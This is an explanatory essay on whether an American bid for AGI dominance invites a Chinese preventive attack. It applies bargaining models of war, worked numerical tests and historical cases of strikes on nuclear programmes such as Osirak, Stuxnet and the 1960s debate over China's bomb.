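# Preventive-attack risk created by a national bid for AGI dominance

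## The claim that racing to AGI invites attack

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and since about 2024 a number of American writers and officials have urged Washington to treat the competition as a race that one country will win for good. Some national security analysts reply that an open American drive to win would be dangerous because China, if it saw that it was about to lose, might sabotage, hack or bomb the project before the American lead became permanent. Judging this argument takes little computer science, but it is hard, mostly because it depends on what governments believe about each other and partly because writers on the subject use a few terms loosely.

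### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), define it in nearly the same words. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, sets a stricter definition in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He requires that AGI also be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help. AI that met his definition would be part of the way to superintelligence, which means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

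The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters when judging claims that "AGI" would be militarily decisive, because those claims fit superintelligence much better. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case of a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival with acceptable losses. Katzke and Futerman concede that with mere AGI, a country might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from having it first, and that other countries could do the same and keep up. Jim Mitre of RAND made a related point in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He said the first-mover advantage (the benefit of reaching AGI first) could be large if AGI produced a sudden "wonder weapon", such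 as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond in kind. But he also observed that, historically, adopting a military technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it.

A bid for AGI dominance is a state's effort to reach AGI or superintelligence first and turn the lead into lasting superiority over its rivals. It requires a government that seeks the lead for that purpose. Competition between American companies doesn't qualify by itself, since they are building AGI for commercial reasons and would presumably continue if Washington had no policy on it. The clearest proposal for a bid came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman, who quote the recommendation, distinguish it from the more ordinary American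 aim of keeping a general technological edge over China, which they judged was still the prevailing aim at the end of 2024.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and Israel struck to keep it from building one. A preemptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt intended to attack.

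Preemptive war may be lawful, as Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues, but preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI nonetheless blur the two terms. Katzke and Futerman, for example, call a strike on an unfinished American superintelligence project "preemptive". By the usual definition it would be preventive, because the attacker would fear what the project might one day allow, with no American attack imminent.

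Mueller also uses "attack" broadly, to cover cyberattacks, covert sabotage, assassinations and coercive threats as well as missile strikes. His possible targets range from data centres, chip foundries and power lines to researchers and investors. Whether any of these attacks is preventive depends on the motive. If China hit an American data centre during a war over Taiwan to weaken the American war effort, that would be an ordinary act of war and little evidence about the dangers of racing to AGI.

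### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that racing invites attack rests on the same main assumption as the case for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", a line that Katzke and Futerman quote. If he is right, the United States could not tolerate an adversary building it first, and the safe course is to win the race. But officials in Beijing can read the same claim and apply the same reasoning to an American lead.

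1. China can see the bid. A project of this size needs data centres, electricity, chips and large numbers of researchers, all of them hard to hide, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank) adds that American security is probably too weak to keep China from tracking technical progress inside the projects. The evidence is in "How Beijing reads the American push for AGI".
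2. China's leaders believe that AGI would be decisive. They must think that the winner could defeat or coerce even a country with nuclear weapons. "How Beijing reads the American push for AGI" takes this up as well.
3. China expects to lose the race, and by a margin that it could not make up afterwards by copying or stealing. This too belongs to "How Beijing reads the American push for AGI".
4. An attack could delay the American project for long enough to matter. "What sabotage, cyberattack or missiles could do to AI development" deals with the means.
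5. The cost of attacking, American retaliation included, looks lower to China's leaders than the cost of defeat. "What an attacker would risk" weighs that cost.
6. So China has reason to attack, and the bid makes the United States less safe. Whether such a reason follows in general is the business of "When a state gains by attacking a rival that is growing stronger", and "What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes" compares the theory with the record. "How likely an attack is, and which side would strike first" puts the pieces together, and "Whether racing still serves the racer" settles what they mean for American safety.

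Much of this list depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which no fact about AI can settle. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable disarming strike against a well-run nuclear force. Even if he is right, a Chinese government that believed otherwise would still have a reason to attack, which is why Mueller, in the same collection, puts so much weight on perception. Leaders could equally underestimate AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their complacency may make preventive war less likely while leaving them careless about AI that escapes control.

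If the danger of war depends on leaders believing in powerful AI, then explaining powerful AI to them could add to the danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised this problem in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) when writing about *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of Burdette and Demelash's study. He grants that the natural answer is that policymakers should know anyway, but he does not think this answer is ironclad.

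The premises must also all be true together, which is a stronger condition than each being plausible. If each of the first five had an 80 per cent chance of being true, a figure used only for illustration, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. But they are surely not independent. If American systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating pace, Chinese leaders would probably become surer that AGI was decisive and, at about the same time, surer that they were losing. *The Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies this as the situation in which a state would be most willing to risk nuclear war. The argument might therefore look weak for years and then become strong rather quickly.

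The argument can also fail because a single premise is false. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives the example of a China that acts as a "fast follower," letting the Americans do the expensive early work, stealing what it can and expecting to put the technology to better use. A government with that plan would not want to destroy the laboratories it was copying from.

Even if every premise holds, a reason to attack does not necessarily lead to an attack. According to Mueller, the race would have to make leaders more interested in using force, and deterrence would then have to fail, meaning that they considered the likely consequences and attacked anyway. Animosity between states has always been common, but it has led to comparatively few wars.

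The last step, that the bid makes the United States less safe, depends on a comparison with announcing no bid. Without one, the United States would still have the world's leading AI companies, and Chinese planners might fear those companies' products whatever Washington said about its intentions. Mueller warns that racing hard makes it more difficult to reassure a rival, but also that restraint may not change the rival's impressions very much. The bid therefore accounts for only part of the danger of a Chinese attack on American AI, and possibly a much smaller part than the whole. That added danger has to be weighed against whatever protection the bid gives against China reaching AGI first, which is the entire reason for making it. The premises don't establish the size of either.

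### Why it matters to a reader who is not worried about AI safety

The argument that racing to AGI invites attack does not depend on AI escaping human control, which is the fear behind many other warnings about the race. If an American superintelligence did exactly what the President told it to do, Beijing would be no better off, and arguably worse off, because an obedient American superintelligence is what it was afraid of. An official who regards talk of rogue AI as nonsense therefore can't dismiss the argument on that ground. The argument concerns only the security of the country doing the racing. An attack would damage American data centres and power lines, and a limited strike between two nuclear-armed states might not stay limited.

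The higher the stakes, the stronger the case for a crash programme to build AGI, and the stronger a rival's motive to stop it tends to be. If AGI is just another useful technology, nobody will start a war over it, but a Manhattan Project for it is also hard to justify. Katzke and Futerman base *The Manhattan Trap* on this link, taking the racer's assumptions as given and asking what else follows from them. The link can fail if two governments view the technology differently. An American official might be right about AGI while his Chinese counterpart paid no attention to it. But someone who defends the race by saying that China is racing too can't make this objection, because they already assume that China takes AGI seriously.

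American analysts also take this reasoning seriously when the roles are reversed. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse a scenario in which China is close to AGI and American officials must decide whether, when and how to intervene.

### How the argument entered the American debate

The argument is young, and most of its literature appeared within about two years.

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which made the case that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did.
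- January 2025: *The Manhattan Trap*, dated the month before, began to circulate, with its claim that the assumptions behind the race also make the race self-defeating.
- February 2025: Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd listed five national security problems of AGI, the fifth being instability caused by the pursuit itself, and Mitre took the list to the Senate on 25 March.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that the threat of sabotage should deter any state from a bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).
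- May 2025: Burdette and Demelash released their study of preventive attack as a RAND working paper, and found the probability of war low in absolute terms.
- September 2025: RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House brought out the collection by Kreps and colleagues, whose contributors disagree over whether a fast race would calm relations between the powers or wreck them.
- April 2026: Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, called an all-out race a serious national security risk for the United States and recommended a more resilient AI industry.
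- August 2026: CNAS concluded that the push toward AGI could raise the risk of military conflict in several ways, while doubting that AGI would turn into geopolitical dominance automatically.

Writers who take preventive conflict seriously "vary dramatically" in how likely they think it is, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). The paper proposes that the United States lower the risk by visibly holding back from systems that would let it dominate its rivals.

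## When a state gains by attacking a rival that is growing stronger

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so each country would have more if they agreed to the same outcome beforehand and skipped the fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that any account of a rational war must therefore show what kept the two sides from such a bargain, as well as why their leaders expected to gain from fighting.

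Preventive war is not adequately explained by the usual account, in which a declining state attacks because it expects its rival to attack later from a stronger position. The rising state does not want to fight while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions to avoid a war. A later war would be destructive too, so it isn't obvious why anyone should expect one.

### Why the deal fails

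Fearon explains preventive attacks as the result of a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more. The declining state can foresee this, so it discounts the promise and may fight while its chances are still good.

A declining state can have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Chinese leaders could be sure that the United States would never invade and still dread having to accept American terms on Taiwan or trade after AGI made the United States much stronger. The problem arises even when both states understand each other perfectly and would like to avoid war, as they do in Fearon's model. A sincere American president would face the same difficulty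 as a cynical one, since neither could bind a successor who had much more power.

Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power and what it would let Russia do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but the promise was hardly worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it once Russia was stronger. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way, and Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's rise made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who thinks preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

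In Fearon's model, the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to fight now. A nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike is probably the closest thing to such a commitment, so it matters a lot whether AGI could disarm one ("What an attacker would risk" discusses Fearon's later doubts that it could).

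### How large a shift in power has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how much power has to shift before bargaining breaks down. He imagines two states dividing a stream of benefits worth one unit in each period. Either can fight to lock in a share of the whole stream, though fighting destroys part of it. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. They are bound to end up fighting if

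δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where

- t is the present period and t+1 the next one;
- M₁(t) is what state 1 can secure for itself by fighting now, counting all later periods, and M₁(t+1) is what it can secure by fighting in the next period;
- M₂(t) is what state 2 can secure by fighting now;
- δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit received a period later;
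- B = 1/(1 − δ) is the present worth of everything there is to divide.

The left side measures how much stronger the rising state becomes in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. War comes when the shift in power is bigger than the surplus.

The rising state can hand over everything in the present period, which is 1. For the future, it can credibly promise only what would be left after it took as much as it could win by fighting, which is δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If the sum of these two amounts is less than M₂(t), the declining state does better by attacking. Rearranging this inequality gives Powell's condition.

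Some invented numbers show how a good deal dies. Let a period be a year and δ be 0.9, so that B is 10. The rising state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting now is then worth 3.2 to the rising state and 4.8 to the declining one. If they agreed to split each year's benefits 45 to 55, they would get 4.5 and 5.5, so both prefer the split to war. But a year later the rising state could get 7.2 by fighting, and it won't go on accepting 4.5. The most that it can credibly offer today is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 7.2), or 3.52. The declining state can get 4.8 by attacking, so it attacks. (In Powell's formula the left side is 3.28 and the right side is 2.)

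For very patient states the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that a war destroys. If d is 0.2, the chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points. The speed of the rise matters as much as its size, because the condition applies to each period separately. If the same rise from 40 to 90 per cent took ten years, at five points a year, the condition would not hold in any year. In this model, an AI that transforms military power within a few months is therefore far more dangerous than one that takes a decade, even if the total shift in power is the same.

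The short form also implies that no shift in power satisfies the condition once a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, because Δ can't be more than 1. A full nuclear exchange between the United States and China would surely destroy that much. Taken literally, then, the model rules out a deliberate all-out war to stop AGI, at least between governments that weigh the losses properly. It doesn't rule out less destructive attacks. But "fighting" in Powell's model means a contest that settles the dispute permanently, whereas hacking a data centre only delays the rival. This difference is the main reason to want a separate test for sabotage.

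Powell's argument about prizes that can't be divided suggests that states would have something to bargain over even if only one could reach AGI first. Two states could award such a prize by a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as it would have in a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. He compares this to binding arbitration, which suits both parties to a lawsuit as long as the loser can't walk away. States can walk away, so he counts prizes that can't be divided as another commitment problem.

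Fearon sees a remedy when one state can reliably give up or transfer the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, so that no state had reason to strike first. The section "Ways to lower the risk of attack" discusses what the equivalent would be for computing power.

*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is more optimistic than *Rationalist Explanations for War* and *War as a Commitment Problem*. Those two papers treat the two sides' interests as known to conflict, while *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that isn't sure whether they do. If that state practises limited containment short of war, a hostile rising state has less reason to fake cooperation. Cooperative behaviour then becomes good enough evidence of benign aims to avert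 a preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary competition in AI, but less so about a declared bid for AGI dominance, which would come close to confirming for Beijing that the goals are incompatible.

### A simpler test

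An official can't estimate Powell's quantities for AGI with any confidence. A cruder test keeps the same logic and is easier to argue about. The declining state attacks if

r × e × L > k

where r is the chance that the rival gets AGI first, e is the share of that chance that the attack removes, L is the loss to the attacker if the rival succeeds, and k is the expected cost of attacking.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders put r at 0.6, e at 0.3 and L at 100. The expected gain from attacking is then 18, so covert sabotage with a k of 5 would be worth doing. But if a missile strike carried a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war, with a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, that risk alone would raise k to 100, more than five times the gain.

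Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change from the starting numbers | Expected gain | Sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Pays (k = 5) | Does not pay (k = 100) |
| Rival is certain to succeed (r = 1) | 30 | Pays (k = 5) | Does not pay (k = 100) |
| Attack removes the whole chance (e = 1) | 60 | Pays (k = 5) | Does not pay (k = 100) |
| Losing is as bad as nuclear war (L = 1,000) | 180 | Pays (k = 5) | Pays (k = 100) |
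| Strike carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war | 18 | Pays (k = 5) | Pays (k = 10) |

At the starting value of L, neither better intelligence about American progress nor better missiles can make the missile strike worthwhile, because even with r and e both at 1, the gain would only equal the cost. The answer depends mainly on the chance of nuclear war, which is part of k. At the starting numbers, no attack is worthwhile once that chance goes above 1.8 per cent. The expected cost of 5 for sabotage is what a half per cent chance of nuclear war would add up to on its own, so that figure is right only if sabotage almost never escalates.

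L is the exception, because leaders who thought losing the race was about as bad as a nuclear war would accept a 10 per cent risk of one. Even then, a strike has to be better than the alternatives as well as better than inaction. With L at 1,000, sabotage that removes 30 per cent of the American chance brings a gain of 180 and an expected loss of 5, for a net gain of 175. A strike that removed the same share would net only 80, and would have to remove more than about 46 per cent to be the better choice. A government that takes AGI extremely seriously might therefore still prefer hacking to a missile strike, and would turn to missiles mainly if hacking failed.

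The loss in the test, L, is the loss to the leaders who decide whether to attack, which may differ from the loss to their country. Powell sketches a model in which a ruling faction fights because winning a war would strengthen its hold on power, even though the country as a whole would do better by settling. If China's leaders thought an American victory in AI would threaten their own rule, their L could be much higher than the national interest alone would suggest.

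L can also include the cost of staying in the race. Powell shows that a state may attack a rival it could deter because deterring it year after year costs more than trying to get rid of the threat. His example is a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". It is unclear whether an AI race could impose a burden on that scale, but China would have more to gain from ending the contest if it had to match American spending for decades.

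The test's main weakness is that it leaves out bargaining. It identifies when attacking beats doing nothing, but the American side can change the result by making a concession that lowers L, provided that Beijing believes the concession will last, which is the commitment problem again. The test also omits what the racer gains from racing, which "Whether racing still serves the racer" adds. "How likely an attack is, and which side would strike first" discusses Burdette and Demelash's four variables, a more detailed way of judging the attacker's choice.

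### Attacking a programme that cannot be seen clearly

Fearon's rising state grows stronger without choosing to, as a country does when its economy expands. An AGI programme is different because someone decides to fund it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments, and that this changes the outcome. If the rival can see the decision perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the investment and there is no war. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence of a programme.

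In the transparent case, peace holds because the would-be builder gives up, which a supporter of racing would not want. In this model, transparency would let China threaten an American bid for AGI dominance, and the United States would then have to abandon the bid or continue and risk an attack. Transparency alone would therefore not make the bid safe. MAIM relies on much the same logic, with sabotage as the threat.

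Secrecy carries its own risk, though, since a rival could attack a harmless project over a bid for dominance that Washington had never made. In the simpler test, r is the attacker's estimate, and an attacker who can't see inside a programme may set it high to be safe.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches, with imperfect intelligence, a rival that may develop nuclear weapons. If the two have no deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Because the programme's progress and its discovery both depend partly on chance, the weapon sometimes arrives by surprise, and the watching state sometimes attacks a programme that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the historical encounters between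 nuclear aspirants and their potential attackers. They also find that slowing a programme down or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation.

China can gain more by waiting to learn how the American project is going. Take a sabotage campaign that costs 12, with e at 0.3 and L at 100 as before. Attacking today, with r at 0.6, gains 18, or 6 after subtracting the cost. But suppose that within a year Chinese intelligence will find out whether the project is on course (r = 0.9) or floundering (r = 0.1), and that the chance of its being on course is five in eight, which makes today's estimate 0.6. If China waits and attacks only if the project is on course, it has a five in eight chance of netting 15, for an average of about 9.4, compared with 6 from attacking today. Waiting stops being the better choice once there is more than roughly a 36 per cent chance that the project will finish,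 or move out of reach, before the year is up. Washington could therefore infer very little about what China would do at the end from its calm response to years of American progress.

Elsewhere, Bas and Coe find that the two sides are most likely to make a deal instead of fighting either early, while the nuclear programme is rudimentary, or late, when the state watching it believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous and is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, whereas sanctions are enough to enforce an early one. A state that expects the generous late offer will refuse the early one and keep building. If this carries over to AI, an American government might rationally turn down talks for years because its bargaining position would be better once it was close to AGI, which is also when an attack would be most likely.

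### Races in which both sides run

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* models one state building nuclear weapons while another tries to stop it, whereas the United States and China are both developing AGI. A small literature models races in which both sides build, but the danger in those models is that an unsafe technology causes an accident that harms everyone, and neither side can attack the other.

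In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) compare races in which the competitors' capabilities are public, known only to their owners, or unknown to anyone. Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because competitors who learn that they are far apart tend to ease off, while those who learn that they are nearly level cut corners on safety. Openness is more dangerous than privacy if a slight lead almost guarantees victory, but it is often safer if chance plays a larger part. An earlier and better-known model by Armstrong and colleagues had found openness more dangerous, but it assumed that the slightest lead wins for certain.

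Hostility between competitors also matters. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a country far behind tends to give up on risky shortcuts, whereas one moderately behind a bitter enemy will take them. They compare this to the end of a race, when the runner most tempted to cheat is close enough to win, but only by cheating.

The simpler test gives some support for reading "sabotage" in place of "cheating". A country just behind the leader can use a short delay to win, so an attack that delays the leader by six months may have a large e for that country, while a country five years behind would get only six months of relief. But the country further behind might also be the most frightened, and these models don't include that fear, so we can't use them to tell which of the two is more likely to attack.

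### Where AGI strains the models

A state that waits to attack until its rival's success seems imminent needs some idea of what success looks like. It has one for nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes a known quantity of fissile material and a test explosion is hard to miss. AGI has no agreed threshold, and a laboratory could meet the common definition without meeting Mueller's stricter one. Chinese intelligence might therefore wait for a sign that never comes, or conclude that its rival had already succeeded and there was nothing left to prevent. A cautious state could respond by attacking early, but that is when its estimate of r is least precise and the case for waiting is strongest.

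Nuclear weapons also have a known worst case. In Bas and Coe's model, no war follows once the weapon exists, because the two sides settle on terms that reflect the new balance, and the watching state loses only some of its bargaining power. Many people who fear AGI think it would take away nearly all of the loser's bargaining power. In Powell's terms, they are claiming that M₁(t+1) would come close to B. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, finds a significant risk of war before any state builds it, especially from the commitment problem. That conclusion is sound if the shift in power is as large as many who fear AGI believe, but nobody has measured the shift, and serious analysts disagree widely about its size.

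Disagreement about how far AGI will shift power can itself lead to an attack. In Fearon's and Powell's models, states agree on the size of the shift, and that shared expectation leads them to fight. Suppose instead that Chinese leaders expect AGI to raise America's chance of winning a war by 50 percentage points, while American officials expect a rise of 10. If a war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, China has a reason to attack when it expects a rise of more than 25 points. Chinese leaders would therefore see a reason to attack, but American officials would not recognize it and so would offer China nothing to prevent it.

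American assurances that AGI was nothing to worry about would probably do little to change Beijing's estimate, because a government that privately expected AGI to be decisive would say the same thing. This is the problem described in Fearon's other explanation for war, that states hold private information and have incentives to misrepresent it. Beijing would have more reason to believe what American officials told Congress when they asked for funding.

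## What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

The closest precedent for attacking an AGI project is attacking a nuclear weapons programme. Governments have considered such attacks fairly often but carried them out much less often. No government has destroyed the nuclear programme of a rival that already had the bomb.

### How often states attack, and whom

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the state building the bomb had a highly autocratic government, or when their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimate for violent conflict is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another team reran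 the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of model.

The statistics rest on a few similar cases. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The first few were Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iraq was either the attacker or the target in every strike he lists between 1945 and 2000, so the finding about autocracies partly reflects Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. Excluding Iran, he also describes seven pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other, which did not yet have the bomb, but held back.

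More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. If that held for AI, the cost of attacking (k in the simpler test) would protect American data centres much less than one would hope. But Fuhrmann's own case histories suggest that these prospects can deter. Washington held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military costs looked too high. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials worried about international condemnation. The findings probably differ because most of the attacking states were already at war with their targets, so retaliation added little to the harm they were already suffering. China would not be in that position if it attacked the United States in peacetime.

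An American AGI project only partly fits the profile of a likely target. The United States and China are hostile to each other, but every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. Fuhrmann explains this by arguing that legislatures and courts restrain democratic leaders, which makes their weapons less frightening. Chinese planners probably would not trust Congress to provide that restraint.

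### Six cases compared

| Case | Fear | Plan | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1961–64 | A nuclear China would weaken the American position in Asia | Air strikes, commando raids from Taiwan, joint action with Moscow | None | None (officials thought an attack might buy four or five years) |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | China's young arsenal, during fighting on the border | Practice strikes on nuclear sites, soundings of foreign governments | Threats | None, but China agreed to border talks |
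| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A bomb in Saddam Hussein's hands | Air raid on the Osirak reactor | Israel destroyed the reactor | Disputed |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A reactor built with North Korean help | Air raid, which Washington declined to carry out | Israel wrecked the reactor | Apparently lasting |
| Stuxnet and Iran, about 2009–10 | Uranium enrichment at Natanz | Covert damage through software | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges failed | Disputed, at most a year or two |
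| Strikes on Iran, 2025–26 | Uranium close to weapons grade | Air and missile strikes | Two rounds of strikes | Unknown |

### The attack that Washington decided against

The American debate over China's bomb is the best documented of these cases, because Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, worked from declassified files. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed sabotage, blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon as ways to prevent one, though General Curtis LeMay's covering memo called overt force unrealistic. In July an American envoy tried without success to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in acting against China. In September Chiang Kai-shek's son came from Taiwan to propose a commando raid,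 and Kennedy asked whether the Chinese wouldn't shoot down the planes. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air attacks, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested considering a nuclear attack too.

The case for attacking China's nuclear programme weakened when Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, examined it. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States was to Chinese ones. In April 1964 he argued that the United States might not know where all the targets for an attack were. Destroying the known ones would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. In the meantime, it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In terms of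 the simpler test, Johnson lowered the estimates of the loss from a rival's success and of the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and he raised the estimate of the harm an attack would bring.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that letting China test was better than attacking it unprovoked, and he accepted their advice. The planner's analysis was not the only influence on him, since an election was weeks away and he wanted no confrontation with China. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

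American intelligence was poor throughout. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb and concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou, the site a sabotage team could most plausibly have destroyed. But China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the Americans believed was unfinished, and a successful raid on Baotou would have left that plant standing. On 15 October, CIA scientists said that a test could happen at any time but would probably happen within six to eight months. China tested the bomb the next day. Bas and Coe's watching state, which attacks when the weapon seems imminent, would have struggled to judge when to attack.

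Burr and Richelson conclude that the State Department's forecast of a cautious nuclear China was far more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Robert Johnson could be calm because the United States was overwhelmingly stronger than China and would stay so after the Chinese test. A Chinese official assessing an American bid for AGI dominance would already be on the weaker side, so the accuracy of that forecast doesn't show that Beijing should be equally relaxed about an American AGI.

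### Moscow's threats in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union considered a similar attack, or at least wanted China to think so. Chinese troops had ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in March 1969, and more fighting followed. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how in June Moscow moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those facilities.

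The Americans disagreed about what the Soviets' question meant. Documents in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) show that the State Department treated it as a curiosity and put the chance of an attack below fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote in the margin of a memo that the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. The State Department's doubts were much like those Robert Johnson had in 1964, that China could rebuild and that an attack might start a long and possibly all-out war. A new problem was that the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese warhead.

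No attack came, and historians still don't know whether Moscow meant to carry one out. In late August the CIA's director told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. Within weeks the threats had pushed Beijing into border talks it had been resisting, which Gerson counts as a rare case of nuclear threats forcing a state to do something. The threats also frightened the Chinese leadership more than Moscow probably intended. Mao left Beijing in October, fearing that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

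Gerson's account of 1969 does not quite support the claim that even a small arsenal deters preventive attack, because China had little confidence in its few weapons and relied mainly on its huge army and the prospect of a long conventional war. The episode does suggest that any visible Chinese preparations to attack American AI projects might be bargaining. American officials would have trouble telling whether they were, as they did in 1969.

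### What the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran bought

Israel's two air raids hit programmes that each depended on a single reactor. Iran tried to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, at the start of the war between the two countries, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor at al Kibar. President George W. Bush thought the mission militarily easy but refused because of the political consequences, so Israel bombed it alone. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few leaders complained. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor, though the civil war that began there in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

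Whether the Osirak raid slowed Iraq's nuclear programme is still disputed. Defenders of the raid point out that the reactor was the centrepiece of the programme and that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, whose articles are cited in Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom*, are sceptical. Sceptics argue that a French-supplied reactor under international inspection was a poor route to a bomb, and that the raid may have pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium.

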